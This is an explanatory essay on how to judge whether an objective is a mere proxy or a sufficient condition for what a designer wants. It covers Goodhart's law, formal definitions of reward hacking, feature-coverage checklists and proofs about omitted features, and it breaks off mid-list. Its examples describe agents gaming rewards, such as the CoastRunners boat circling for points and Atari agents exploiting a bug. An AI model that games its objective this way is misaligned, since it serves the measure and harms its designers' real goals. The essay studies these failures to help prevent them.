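# How to judge whether an objective covers what matters: proxies and sufficient conditions

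## What separates a proxy from a sufficient condition

When people want something that is hard to measure, they usually measure something else. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives the examples of test scores for education, GDP for welfare, and step counts for health. Each number is related to what people care about but isn't all of it.

The *target* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. A *measure* is any quantity, score or definition that stands for the target. It becomes an *objective* when a person or system tries to increase it. A *proxy* is a measure that tracks the target in the conditions where people chose it, but isn't guaranteed to elsewhere. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely a process searches for options that score higher on the objective. A program that tries ten million designs exerts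 far more of it than an employer choosing between two applicants.

Some measures have a guarantee as well as a good record. A *sufficiency condition* is a condition on a measure that, if met, guarantees that the measure serves the target over a stated range and within a stated tolerance. Before handing an objective to a strong optimiser, a designer needs to know whether any such condition holds.

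### The nail factory and Goodhart's law

The usual illustration is a story about a Soviet nail factory, which is best read as a parable because its basis in fact is doubtful. In the version the alignment researcher John Wentworth tells in *Why Agent Foundations*, planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and within a few years it was making huge numbers of tiny ones, more like thumbtacks. The planners then rewarded total weight, and the factory made nails like lumps of steel, which were not much use for nailing things either.

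The goal was useful nails. Before factories were rewarded for the number of nails they made, that number was a reasonable measure of the goal, because a factory that made twice as many ordinary nails had made about twice as much of what builders needed. This relation held because nobody had a reason to make thumbtacks until the reward was introduced.

Economists and computer scientists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits this sentence to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, and *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's open scholarship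 glossary, traces it to her 1997 article on audit in British universities. Strathern used "target" to mean the number that people try to raise (an objective), not the thing they originally wanted.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, so not every proxy becomes harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that stronger optimisation does not always lower the target either, because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. Each measure therefore needs to be examined separately.

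### A record of the past and a claim about new cases

A condition is sufficient for a result if the result holds whenever the condition does. It is necessary if the result never holds without it. A sharp point is necessary for a good nail but not sufficient, since thumbtacks have sharp points too. Passing a fair set of tests is likewise necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a coding model that produces sophisticated code that passes every supplied test but fails on an input nobody tried.

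Someone who calls a measure a good proxy is reporting an association that has already been observed. Formal definitions also rely on an association. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation, by collecting reward. The true reward expresses the target, and the program optimises a proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition in 2024, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it. It requires the two rewards to correlate under a base policy, the ordinary behaviour used as the reference point. They count the proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy did. A reward can therefore meet their definition of a proxy and still leave the designer worse off than under the base policy.

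Correlation with the target is weak evidence that a proxy is a sufficient condition, because the correlation describes outcomes that some earlier process produced, and a policy that maximises the proxy produces new ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* states that a positive correlation between a proxy M and a target V in a reference distribution does not imply that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V.

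El-Mhamdi and Hoang quantify this weakness. They treat the measure as the goal plus an independent error, and calculate how selective one can safely be. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large ones are not very rare, it can be counter-productive to select a smaller share of top scorers than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, that share is about half of all candidates. At 0.99 it is 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normally distributed errors, the danger almost disappears. Their rough rule for that case allows selection down to about one candidate in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. The correlation is the same for both kinds of error. Only the rare large errors differ, and a sample of ordinary cases contains very few of them.

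A claim of sufficiency covers cases that nobody has looked at yet. The clearest example is in mathematics, where a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs. For someone who wants a valid proof of a precisely stated theorem, the checker's acceptance is enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat this as an exceptional case in which the gap between proxy and true objective can disappear.

Most guarantees hold only over a limited range of cases. The hinge loss, for example, is a penalty that programmers minimise because the number of classification errors is hard to optimise directly. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 on every image the classifier gets wrong, so an average loss of 0.02 over a population of images guarantees an error rate of at most 2 per cent on that population, but guarantees nothing about other images. A cow detector that does well on cows in grassy fields may rely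 on the grass and fail to recognise a cow on sand. A low average loss on the grassy-field images is therefore a sufficient condition for a low error rate on those images, but only a proxy for a low error rate on beach images.

### Four promises

A designer who calls a measure sufficient may be promising any of four things.

- The measure stays close to the target everywhere. A kitchen scale that is never more than two grams out, at any weight it can hold, is an example.
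- The measure never reverses the target's ordering. Letter grades worked out from exam marks lose detail, but they never put a weaker paper above a stronger one.
- The measure carries all the information about the target that the decision needs. To estimate the bias of a coin from a hundred independent tosses, the number of heads is enough and the order of the tosses adds nothing; statisticians call such a summary sufficient.
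- A score past some threshold guarantees an acceptable result. A fence that is two metres high at every point keeps in a dog that can jump one and a half, and a third metre adds nothing.

None of these implies all the others. The kitchen scale reads close to the true weight but can still rank a 101-gram apple above a 103-gram one. A scale that always reads double ranks apples perfectly but gets every weight wrong. A score equal to the target multiplied by minus one contains all the information about the target, but maximising it gives the worst available result. The fence example leaves open what happens with dogs that can jump higher than two metres.

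*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward as unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return.

Wentworth gives an engineering example of a guarantee about information. The designers of a secure device want no secrets to leak through its stray radio signal, so they make the signal uncorrelated with the data inside. An adversary still recovers some of the data from fourth-order statistics, which correlation does not measure. Requiring zero mutual information is stricter because it rules out every kind of statistical dependence, so an adversary can learn nothing about the data from the signal, however much effort they spend. Wentworth offers this as a model for the search for robust formal definitions.

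Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua replace the single objective with a collection of requirements, each with a loss (a score for how badly the system did), a distribution of examples and a threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover imitation of human drivers in ordinary traffic and another the probability of collision in hazardous situations. If both were averaged into one score, a model could improve that score by predicting routine trajectories more accurately even as its responses to rare hazards got worse. Separate thresholds prevent this trade-off because reducing the loss on a requirement that is already met brings no further credit.

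### Why a small error everywhere does little harm

Closeness gives the simplest guarantee of the four, and the proof is short. Let T(x) be the target value of an option x, and let P(x) be its proxy score on the same scale. Suppose the two differ by at most e for every option the optimiser could choose. Let a be the option with the highest target value and b the option with the highest proxy score.

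1. T(b) ≥ P(b) − e, because the score of b overstates its value by at most e.
2. P(b) ≥ P(a), because b has the highest proxy score.
3. P(a) ≥ T(a) − e, because the score of a understates its value by at most e.

Together, they give T(b) ≥ T(a) − 2e, so the target value of the option that maximises the proxy is at most 2e below that of the best option.

Here is a case with e = 0.05:

| Option | Target value | Proxy score |
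|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The proxy picks B, which loses 0.09 relative to A, just under the maximum of 0.10. It could not have picked C, the really bad option, because an error of 0.05 is too small to rank C above A.

The argument doesn't depend on how strong the optimiser is. A perfect optimiser loses at most 2e, and one that falls short of the best proxy score by d loses at most 2e + d. But e must bound the error in the whole outcome. If an agent collects reward over a thousand steps and the proxy may be wrong by e at each, the error over the full run can reach 1,000e. The proxy and what it stands for must also share a scale, so a count of nails needs converting into units of usefulness before anyone can measure its error.

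Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, hold that an inexact metric necessarily diverges from the goal in the tail, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Option B, for example, scores 0.76 but has a value of 0.71. Their simple model uses normally distributed noise, so the error has no upper limit. If the error is capped, the metric still diverges from the goal, but the possible loss of value is limited.

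A proxy's closeness to true utility is sufficient for a small loss, but not necessary. In one of Neth's examples, two good features, x and y, cannot fall below zero or sum to more than 5. True utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. The proxy is off by 5 when x is 5 and y is 0, but maximising it gives y = 5, which also maximises true utility. So a measure that fails a sufficient condition may still be harmless, though the condition no longer guarantees it.

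Wentworth suggests viewing Goodhart's law as a failure of generalisation, in which optimisation pushes things into new regimes where the proxy does not work as intended. The 2e bound supports that reading because it shows that approximation alone is not enough to cause the failure. If the planners' count had misjudged the usefulness of every possible batch by at most 2 points in 100, the factory's choice would have been at most 4 points worse than the best possible batch. But the count was roughly right about ordinary nails and wildly wrong about thumbtacks, and rewarding it moved production to thumbtacks.

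### Close almost everywhere

It is not enough for the bound to hold nearly everywhere. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two trains approaching a junction. An agent controls two switches, so there are four possible settings, and the trains crash if both turn.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
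| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values match the human ones exactly in three of the four settings, but maximising the agent's values still causes the crash. The largest error is 1, so the bound allows a loss of up to 2. Since the scale only runs from 0 to 1, the bound provides no guarantee.

More agreement of the same kind does not help much. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where no state is perfect and human value differs between states, one disagreement in the wrong place is enough for the worst outcome. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, so a check that permits one error in a million settings still lets a catastrophic proxy through. In a continuous world, however small the tolerance and however rarely the proxy may exceed it, some proxy passes the check and drives human value to its minimum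 when maximised. The proof constructs this proxy by adding a thin spike to the human value function at its lowest point.

These are existence results, so they don't estimate how often training would produce such a proxy, and Cross and colleagues describe their own construction as not particularly natural. The results do settle what sampling can establish. A test on randomly drawn cases estimates an average error or a rate of disagreement, whereas e is a maximum.

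### What a sufficiency claim must name

Anyone claiming that a measure is sufficient needs to specify the target, the range of situations, the optimiser and its strength, and the tolerance.

If the target is vague, the rest can't be checked. Even the proof checker guarantees only that the proof is valid for the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem the writer had in mind. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge a similar limit in their framework, where choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions remains an open problem.

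The *range* has to include every situation the optimiser can bring about, not just those people have met so far. For the cow detector that means sand as well as grass, and for the trains it means the crash setting, however rare.

The *optimiser* matters because a claim can be true of a weak one and false of a strong one. Cross and colleagues give their optimisers a power k. At k = 0 the optimiser leaves the probabilities of the various states as they were, and as k grows it moves probability towards states that score higher. One version, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each state's starting probability by exp(k × score) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that in ordinary running the three safe settings come up equally often and the crash setting once in a thousand times. The agent's values then correlate with the human ones at about 0.99. Applying the formula gives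 these averages:

| Optimising power k | Average agent value | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

A test of this proxy at a power of 10 would have shown a clear improvement and no sign of trouble, but at a power of 100 the trains crash more than 98 per cent of the time. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue for a general version of this pattern. They study objectives that score outcomes rather than actions, and set out conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe, a sufficiently capable agent produces catastrophe, and an agent held to the right level of capability produces something valuable. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would do little damage, because even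 getting a change accepted takes real competence.

The *tolerance* is the largest loss, in units of the target, that still counts as success. It is 2e in the bound above and zero for the proof checker. The self-driving car has a separate tolerance for each requirement, because one that suits lane position would be far too loose for collisions. Two people who agree on every fact about a measure can still disagree about whether it is sufficient if one accepts a loss of 0.1 and the other does not.

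## Listing what the objective leaves out

A designer can start checking a measure before collecting any data, by comparing everything the target depends on with what the measure responds to.

1. Write down each feature of the world that makes the target better or worse.
2. Mark the features that the measure responds to. A feature gets a mark if changing it alone, with everything else fixed, moves the score in the right direction.
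3. Write down anything else that moves the score.
4. For each unmarked feature, ask whether it competes with the marked ones for money, time or attention. If it does, ask how low it could fall and whether the result would still be acceptable.

*Coverage* is the extent to which a measure responds to all the features that matter to the target. Neth calls a measure that responds to only some of them a *subset proxy*, and one of his examples is a university department that maximises its publication count. Research success depends on the number of papers and on how significant and original they are, but the count measures only the number. In step 3, we find that the department can raise its count by publishing nearly the same result several times. In step 4, we find that papers compete for time, because a year spent on one important paper leaves no time for five slight ones. In Neth's example,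 the extra publishing helps research at first, but the department then floods journals with variations of the same paper.

### Too narrow and too broad

Educational testers look for the same gaps in exams. They call the ability or quality they want to measure the *construct*. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Samuel Messick, 1995) describes two main threats to a test's validity. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct, as when a language exam doesn't test speaking. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, the test is too broad, so scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when a language exam rewards neat handwriting.

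Messick holds that both threats are present in every assessment, so finding one is no reason to discard a measure. The designer has to judge how much damage the threat does.

Irrelevant variance can push scores down or up. A test of subject knowledge written in difficult prose gives scores that are too low to people who know the subject but read poorly. A musician who has already practised the piece set for a sight-reading exam gets a score that is too high. In an objective, inflated scores are usually the greater danger, because optimisation selects for them.

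*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses this in a formula. It concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and splits the reward r into two parts:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is the probability that an answer is truly acceptable, s is a spurious feature that happened to be rewarded in the preference data, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the reward is aligned. Suppose α is 0.8 and the spurious feature is a confident tone. A hesitant answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0.72, while a confident answer with q = 0.7 and s = 1 gets 0.76. The worse answer gets the higher reward even though q has four-fifths of the weight. The paper also constructs a case in which training on such a reward lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward appears predictive in training.

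Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what people will do with the score. Reading skill distorts a test of subject knowledge, but Messick counts it as relevant if the score has to predict success in a job that needs both. He calls the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas, for example, might be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Shepard (2016) likewise argues that researchers should organise validation around particular uses of a test. A designer who uses one measure for two purposes therefore needs a separate list of what it leaves out for each.

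R Computing Lab's textbook chapter *Unified validity and threats* describes how testers can check a test's questions against its outline. The test is too narrow if it has no questions on parts of the outline, and too broad if it has questions that match nothing in the outline. Steps 2 and 3 apply the same comparison to an objective.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of an omitted feature. The researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a computer game in which boats race around a course. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and, preferably, ahead of the other boats, but the game instead awards points for hitting blocks along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

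A coverage list for this reward is short:

| Feature | Part of the target? | Does the score respond to it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the course | Yes | No |
| Finishing quickly | Yes | No |
| Finishing ahead of other boats | Yes | No |
| Hitting a block for the first time | No | Yes |
| Hitting the same block again after it reappears | No | Yes |

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three blocks again and again, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. On average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players, and its score was higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

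The score had both of Messick's faults, since it left out finishing and counted repeat hits. A list would have shown that no feature of the target had a mark and that repeat hits earned points. A designer could not have predicted the lagoon from that, but it would have been enough to make them ask whether a boat could keep scoring without finishing.

DeepMind (2020) treats the blocks as a shaping reward, an extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based reward equals the change in a rating of the agent's position, so the rewards over a lap that ends where it began add up to zero. The blocks gave a reward on every lap, which made circling the best policy.

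### Kinds of proxy

A measure can also fail without leaving anything out. Neth describes proxies that depend on all the right features but combine them in a simpler formula, such as x + y when the target is a weighted sum with unknown weights. He also describes correlated proxies, which depend on none of the target's features, only on something people believe is correlated with them.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted faulty rewards differently. They built nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They classed a reward as *misweighting* if it captured the right considerations with the wrong relative importance, *ontological* if it used different considerations to capture the same concept, and *scope* if it measured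 the right considerations over too small an area or time. The two schemes overlap like this:

| Fault in the measure | Neth's kind | Pan and colleagues' label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a feature out | Subset | Ontological | Pandemic policy scored on health and the economy but not on political cost |
| Gives features the wrong weights | Simpler formula | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for acceleration in traffic |
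| Uses a different feature | Correlated | Ontological | Average speed in place of commute time |
| Covers only some places or times | Subset, if each place is a separate feature | Scope | Speed on highways but not on local streets |

The ontological label covers both omitting a feature and substituting something else for it. The designer can repair an omission by adding the missing feature, but must ask of a substitution whether the substitute and the feature can diverge.

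Scope errors are easy to miss on a coarse list. A city that lists "congestion" as a single item and measures highway speeds will mark the item as covered, even though it isn't measuring local streets. Listing highways and local streets separately makes the gap visible, along with the likely result that traffic will move onto local streets. Groups of people and periods of time can be listed separately for the same reason.

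Pan and colleagues trained agents on each of the nine proxies and measured their true reward. Five proxies lowered it: one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four ontological ones and the single scope error. Nine hand-built rewards are too few to show that wrong weights are generally safer than missing features. One of the other three misweighted rewards, in the Atari game, also lowered the true reward when the agent trained for longer.

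In the pandemic task, the larger models imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger models did well on health and the economy. But they imposed severe restrictions when the public could see few signs of infection. That is politically damaging, and the proxy left out political damage.

In the traffic task, a policy that controlled some of the cars was supposed to shorten commutes, and its proxy was average speed. Smaller models merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Average speed went up because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the average commute got longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

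In the insulin case, whether the objective leaves something out depends on what the patient cares about. The proxy was the patient's health risk. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money, including emergency visits at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit. The larger models reduced the risk by giving more insulin, but their treatment cost more overall. For a patient who cares only about health, the proxy would have left nothing out.

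One of the Atari rewards had an irrelevant feature that did little harm. The proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score, which goes up when the plane destroys enemies. The more capable agents shot less but survived much longer, and they gained points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without flying.

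A merely correlated proxy is the hardest kind to assess from a list, because none of the target's features get a mark and only the correlation supports using the measure. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that Laidlaw and colleagues' definition lets the proxy and true rewards differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never visits. Liu and colleagues train agents against the worst true reward consistent with the known correlation. When the designer can list features and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, the worst case is a set of weights, which indicates the features on which the agent's policy is most vulnerable.

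### Why omitted features run down

Step 4 of the procedure covers competition for resources because an omitted feature is in most danger when it draws on the same resources as the features in the proxy. Economists have studied this in principal–agent models, where one person designs incentives for another whose actions are hard to observe. Marklund and colleagues connect that work to misspecified objectives in AI, since in both cases optimising a measurable proxy can lead away from what the designer wants.

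Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. It has five parts.

- A state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each feature a person cares about. More of each is better.
- Each feature i has a lower bound bᵢ, below which it cannot go.
- All the features share a cost C(s), which is continuous and goes up whenever any feature goes up. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are affordable.
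- True utility U depends on all L features. The proxy depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. Both are continuous and strictly increasing in every feature they depend on.
- The optimiser moves through the feasible states, those that are affordable and respect the lower bounds, and pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value. The model assumes nothing else about its route.

If this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state. The proof is by contradiction.

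1. Suppose the process has settled, and some unmentioned feature k is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower k slightly. The proxy score stays the same, because it does not depend on k, and the cost falls.
3. Spend the saving on a feature that the proxy does depend on. The new state is still feasible and has a higher proxy score.
4. The process had therefore not reached the highest proxy score, which contradicts step 1.

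Neth observes that this argument doesn't require true utility to rise with the features in the proxy, so it covers correlated proxies too. If the target x and the proxy y draw on the same resources, maximising y pushes x to its lower bound, however strongly the two were correlated before. This result depends on the shared resources. In the Atari case, staying alive also earned points, so the agent had no reason to give up one for the other.

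Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no feature can fall below zero and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each. One route the optimiser could take is this:

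| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility improves at first because the more of a feature there already is, the more resources it takes to add to it. At the start, giving up a little diversity frees enough resources to add about twice that amount of revenue. Once revenue has reached 7 and diversity has fallen to 1, giving up the same amount of diversity adds only about a seventh of that amount. The proxy does not reflect this change, so the optimiser keeps giving up diversity for revenue.

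Adding features to the proxy helps, but in this example it does not remove the problem. If the proxy is the sum of any three of the four features, true utility ends at about 17.3, still below its starting value of 18.

### How low the lower bounds are

An omitted feature at its lower bound isn't always a disaster. The harm depends on how bad the lower bound is, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem makes this precise. They call optimisation *u-costly* if driving the proxy to its highest value leaves true utility, in the limit, no higher than u. (If the proxy score only comes close to its highest value again and again without settling there, the requirement is that true utility keeps dropping to u or approaching it.) The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

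- For every real number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every real number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy based on fewer than L features, and every unmentioned feature k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly if the lower bound bₖ is below B.

A set is compact here if it is bounded and includes its own boundary. The set in the theorem takes account of cost but not of the lower bounds. Loosely, compactness means that going far enough in any direction either exceeds the cost limit or brings utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the set is compact if utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms for the features, the cost of a further increase in any feature stays above some positive minimum, and the extra utility per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as a feature grows, which is a form of diminishing returns.

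Neth illustrates the role of the lower bound with a smaller example. The features are happiness, x, and beauty, y, and neither can fall below 0. The cost limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone.

True utility is highest when the budget is divided equally. Then 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64. Maximising the proxy pushes y down to 0. Since 2⁰ = 1, this leaves 2ˣ ≤ 19, so x and true utility both end at about 4.25.

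Changing only the lower bound on y gives these results:

| Lower bound on y | Final x | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Reducing the lower bound on y further gains the optimiser almost nothing, since x can never exceed 4.32. The optimiser still reduces y to the bound for that small gain, so true utility falls by nearly the full drop in y. Final utility reaches 0 when the lower bound is about −4.32, which is B in the theorem for u = 0.

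### Neth's objections and the balance conditions

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail, because it does not by itself make true utility fall. His example satisfies compactness, yet a process that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 begins with a utility of 4 and ends with 4.25. The lower bound on beauty stops the decline before it does net harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still holds, because they state that the lower bound must be sufficiently low. But a designer who has established only compactness does not know whether optimising the proxy will make things worse than they are now.

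Compactness also excludes every utility function that has a lower bound. If U can never go below −100, every affordable state has a utility of at least −100, so the theorem's set for u = −100 is the whole affordable region. That region is unbounded because the cost function always permits lower values of each feature. But proxies can fail even when utility has a lower bound. Neth shows this by passing x + y through an S-shaped function whose values stay between 0 and 1. The ranking of states, and therefore the best state, stays the same, and maximising x still leads to the same poor corner, but compactness no longer holds.

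He proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy takes all the unmentioned features to their lower bounds, so it cannot maximise true utility when Minimal Balance holds.

*Actual Balance* holds if some feature the proxy leaves out starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. A process that settles on the highest proxy score must then end in a worse state than it started in. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, but not the reverse.

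For the research department, a designer could check Actual Balance by asking whether any number of completely insignificant papers the department could produce would make its research better than it is today. If not, maximising the publication count will eventually do harm. The designer doesn't have to quantify research success, because Actual Balance depends only on how states rank against each other. Checking Minimal Balance requires even less, since the designer only has to know which states are best. Rescaling utility can remove Compactness even when the ranking stays the same, as it did with the S-shaped function.

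An omission can be harmless even when compactness holds. Neth again uses x + 2y as the true utility and y as the proxy, but with the constraint 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Raising x uses up much of the limit and y counts double, so the best available state has x at 0, and maximising y reaches it. Minimal Balance fails here, as it should for a harmless proxy.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible in general because the world tends to be at least somewhat well-rounded, and there is often some reason for the way things are. This assumption about the starting point fails when the starting point is poor. The happiness and beauty example shows both cases and two ways to measure the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum.

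| Starting state (x, y) | Utility at start | Utility at proxy maximum | Actual proxy loss | Ideal proxy loss | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 2.40 | Holds |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | −0.25 | 2.40 | Fails |

The negative loss in the second row is a small gain. Someone at (2, 2) does better by maximising happiness than by doing nothing, but still ends up far below the best result. Someone at (3, 3) would do better by doing nothing.

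Ideal proxy loss also limits how much utility is worth giving up for better measurement. Because the ideal loss is 2.40, giving up 2 units of utility to find out the true utility function and maximise it is better than maximising the proxy, but giving up 3 units is worse.

All these results describe where optimisation ends, but not how fast it gets there. True utility might improve for a long time before it falls, as in the recommendation example, or it might fall from the first step. The balance conditions can't distinguish these cases, so a designer can't use them to decide when to change the proxy or stop optimising.

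### Features nobody thought of

The model starts from a complete set of L features, but a real list contains only what its writers thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider it intractable to list everything people care about. Their proof that features left out of the objective fall to their lower bounds applies even to features no one knows about. If the research department's list omits the time staff spend teaching students, and teaching competes with writing papers, then teaching declines along with significance and originality, and no one could tell from the list that this would happen.

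A list on which every feature has a mark is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it rules out only the omissions that the people who wrote it could name. Neth notes that using several measures at once has the same limit, since a set of proxies can still miss features that nobody can measure. This applies to a rubric with fifty criteria as much as to a single score.

Messick suggests some ways to find features missing from the list. Testers can ask people to think aloud while they answer, which may reveal that they are earning points in an unintended way. Testers can also try to anticipate the consequences of using a test, so that they know where to look for side effects. Messick treats unintended consequences as evidence about what the scores mean, and a designer can likewise use them to add the features that suffered to the list. This evidence is available only after somebody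 has used the measure. For example, the researchers at OpenAI discovered the circling boat after training an agent on the score.

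## Testing whether a formal definition captures the concept

A formal definition, unlike a list of features, can cover cases nobody thought of. The designers of a secure device don't need to name every trick for extracting secrets from its radio signal if they can prove that no trick works. But their proof is about a formula, so they still have to check that the formula matches their idea of secrecy.

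*Why Agent Foundations* calls a formula that passes this check the *True Name* of the concept, meaning a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended under heavy optimisation pressure. Calling a formula a True Name therefore means claiming that satisfying it is sufficient for the concept to hold, including in every case a strong optimiser could find. Wentworth thinks True Names exist but few people have the skill to find them, so he isn't surprised that many assume every measure is an imperfect proxy.

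People sometimes manage without a formal definition. The one-time pad, a cipher that mixes each message with a fresh random key, seemed obviously secure long before anyone proved it. Markets and reputations led nail producers to supply good nails before economists had a mathematical theory of either. But Wentworth points out that people also got encryption and markets wrong repeatedly, often disastrously, because it was hard to see which parts of a working system were essential.

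A designer with a candidate formula can test it in four steps:

1. Change something that is irrelevant to the concept, and check that the score stays the same.
2. Look for different formulas that would have seemed just as reasonable.
3. Work out what the highest-scoring case would look like.
4. Prove from the definition the properties that people expect of the concept, then look for them in real systems.

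### Zero correlation and zero mutual information

Wentworth's secure device shows how much can depend on the choice of formula. Let X be a secret that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and suppose the device emits the signal Y = X². Correlation is

ρ = (E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]) / (σₓσᵧ)

where E is an average and σ is a standard deviation. Here XY equals X³, which averages 0, and X also averages 0. The correlation is therefore exactly 0, even though the signal depends on nothing except the secret.

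Mutual information compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the secret and the signal were independent:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))]

| X | Y | p(x, y) | p(x)p(y) | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.195 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.195 |

The total is about 0.918 bits. The secret contains log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, so the signal reveals more than half of it. Seeing the signal raises an adversary's chance of guessing the secret from one-third to two-thirds, because Y = 0 identifies the secret and Y = 1 leaves two possibilities.

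The mutual information between a secret X and a signal Y is zero only if p(x, y) = p(x)p(y) for every pair of values. Observing Y then doesn't change the probabilities of X. Processing the signal doesn't help the adversary either, because no function of Y can contain more information about X than Y does.

### Changing what should not matter

How much a signal leaks shouldn't depend on how people label the secrets. If the designers rename the secret −1 as 1 and the secret 1 as 2 without changing the signal, the adversary learns exactly as much as before, but the correlation rises from 0 to 0.87. The mutual information is still 0.918 bits because it depends only on probabilities. Correlation fails this test as a measure of leakage, and the designers could have found this out without imagining any attack.

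A well-known exchange between Wentworth and Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, turned on the same test. Shimi wanted to clarify *goal-directedness*, roughly the extent to which a system acts in pursuit of a goal. In *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, he defined four numbers for each possible goal:

- how complex the goal is;
- how often the system reaches it, corrected for how easy it is to reach by acting at random;
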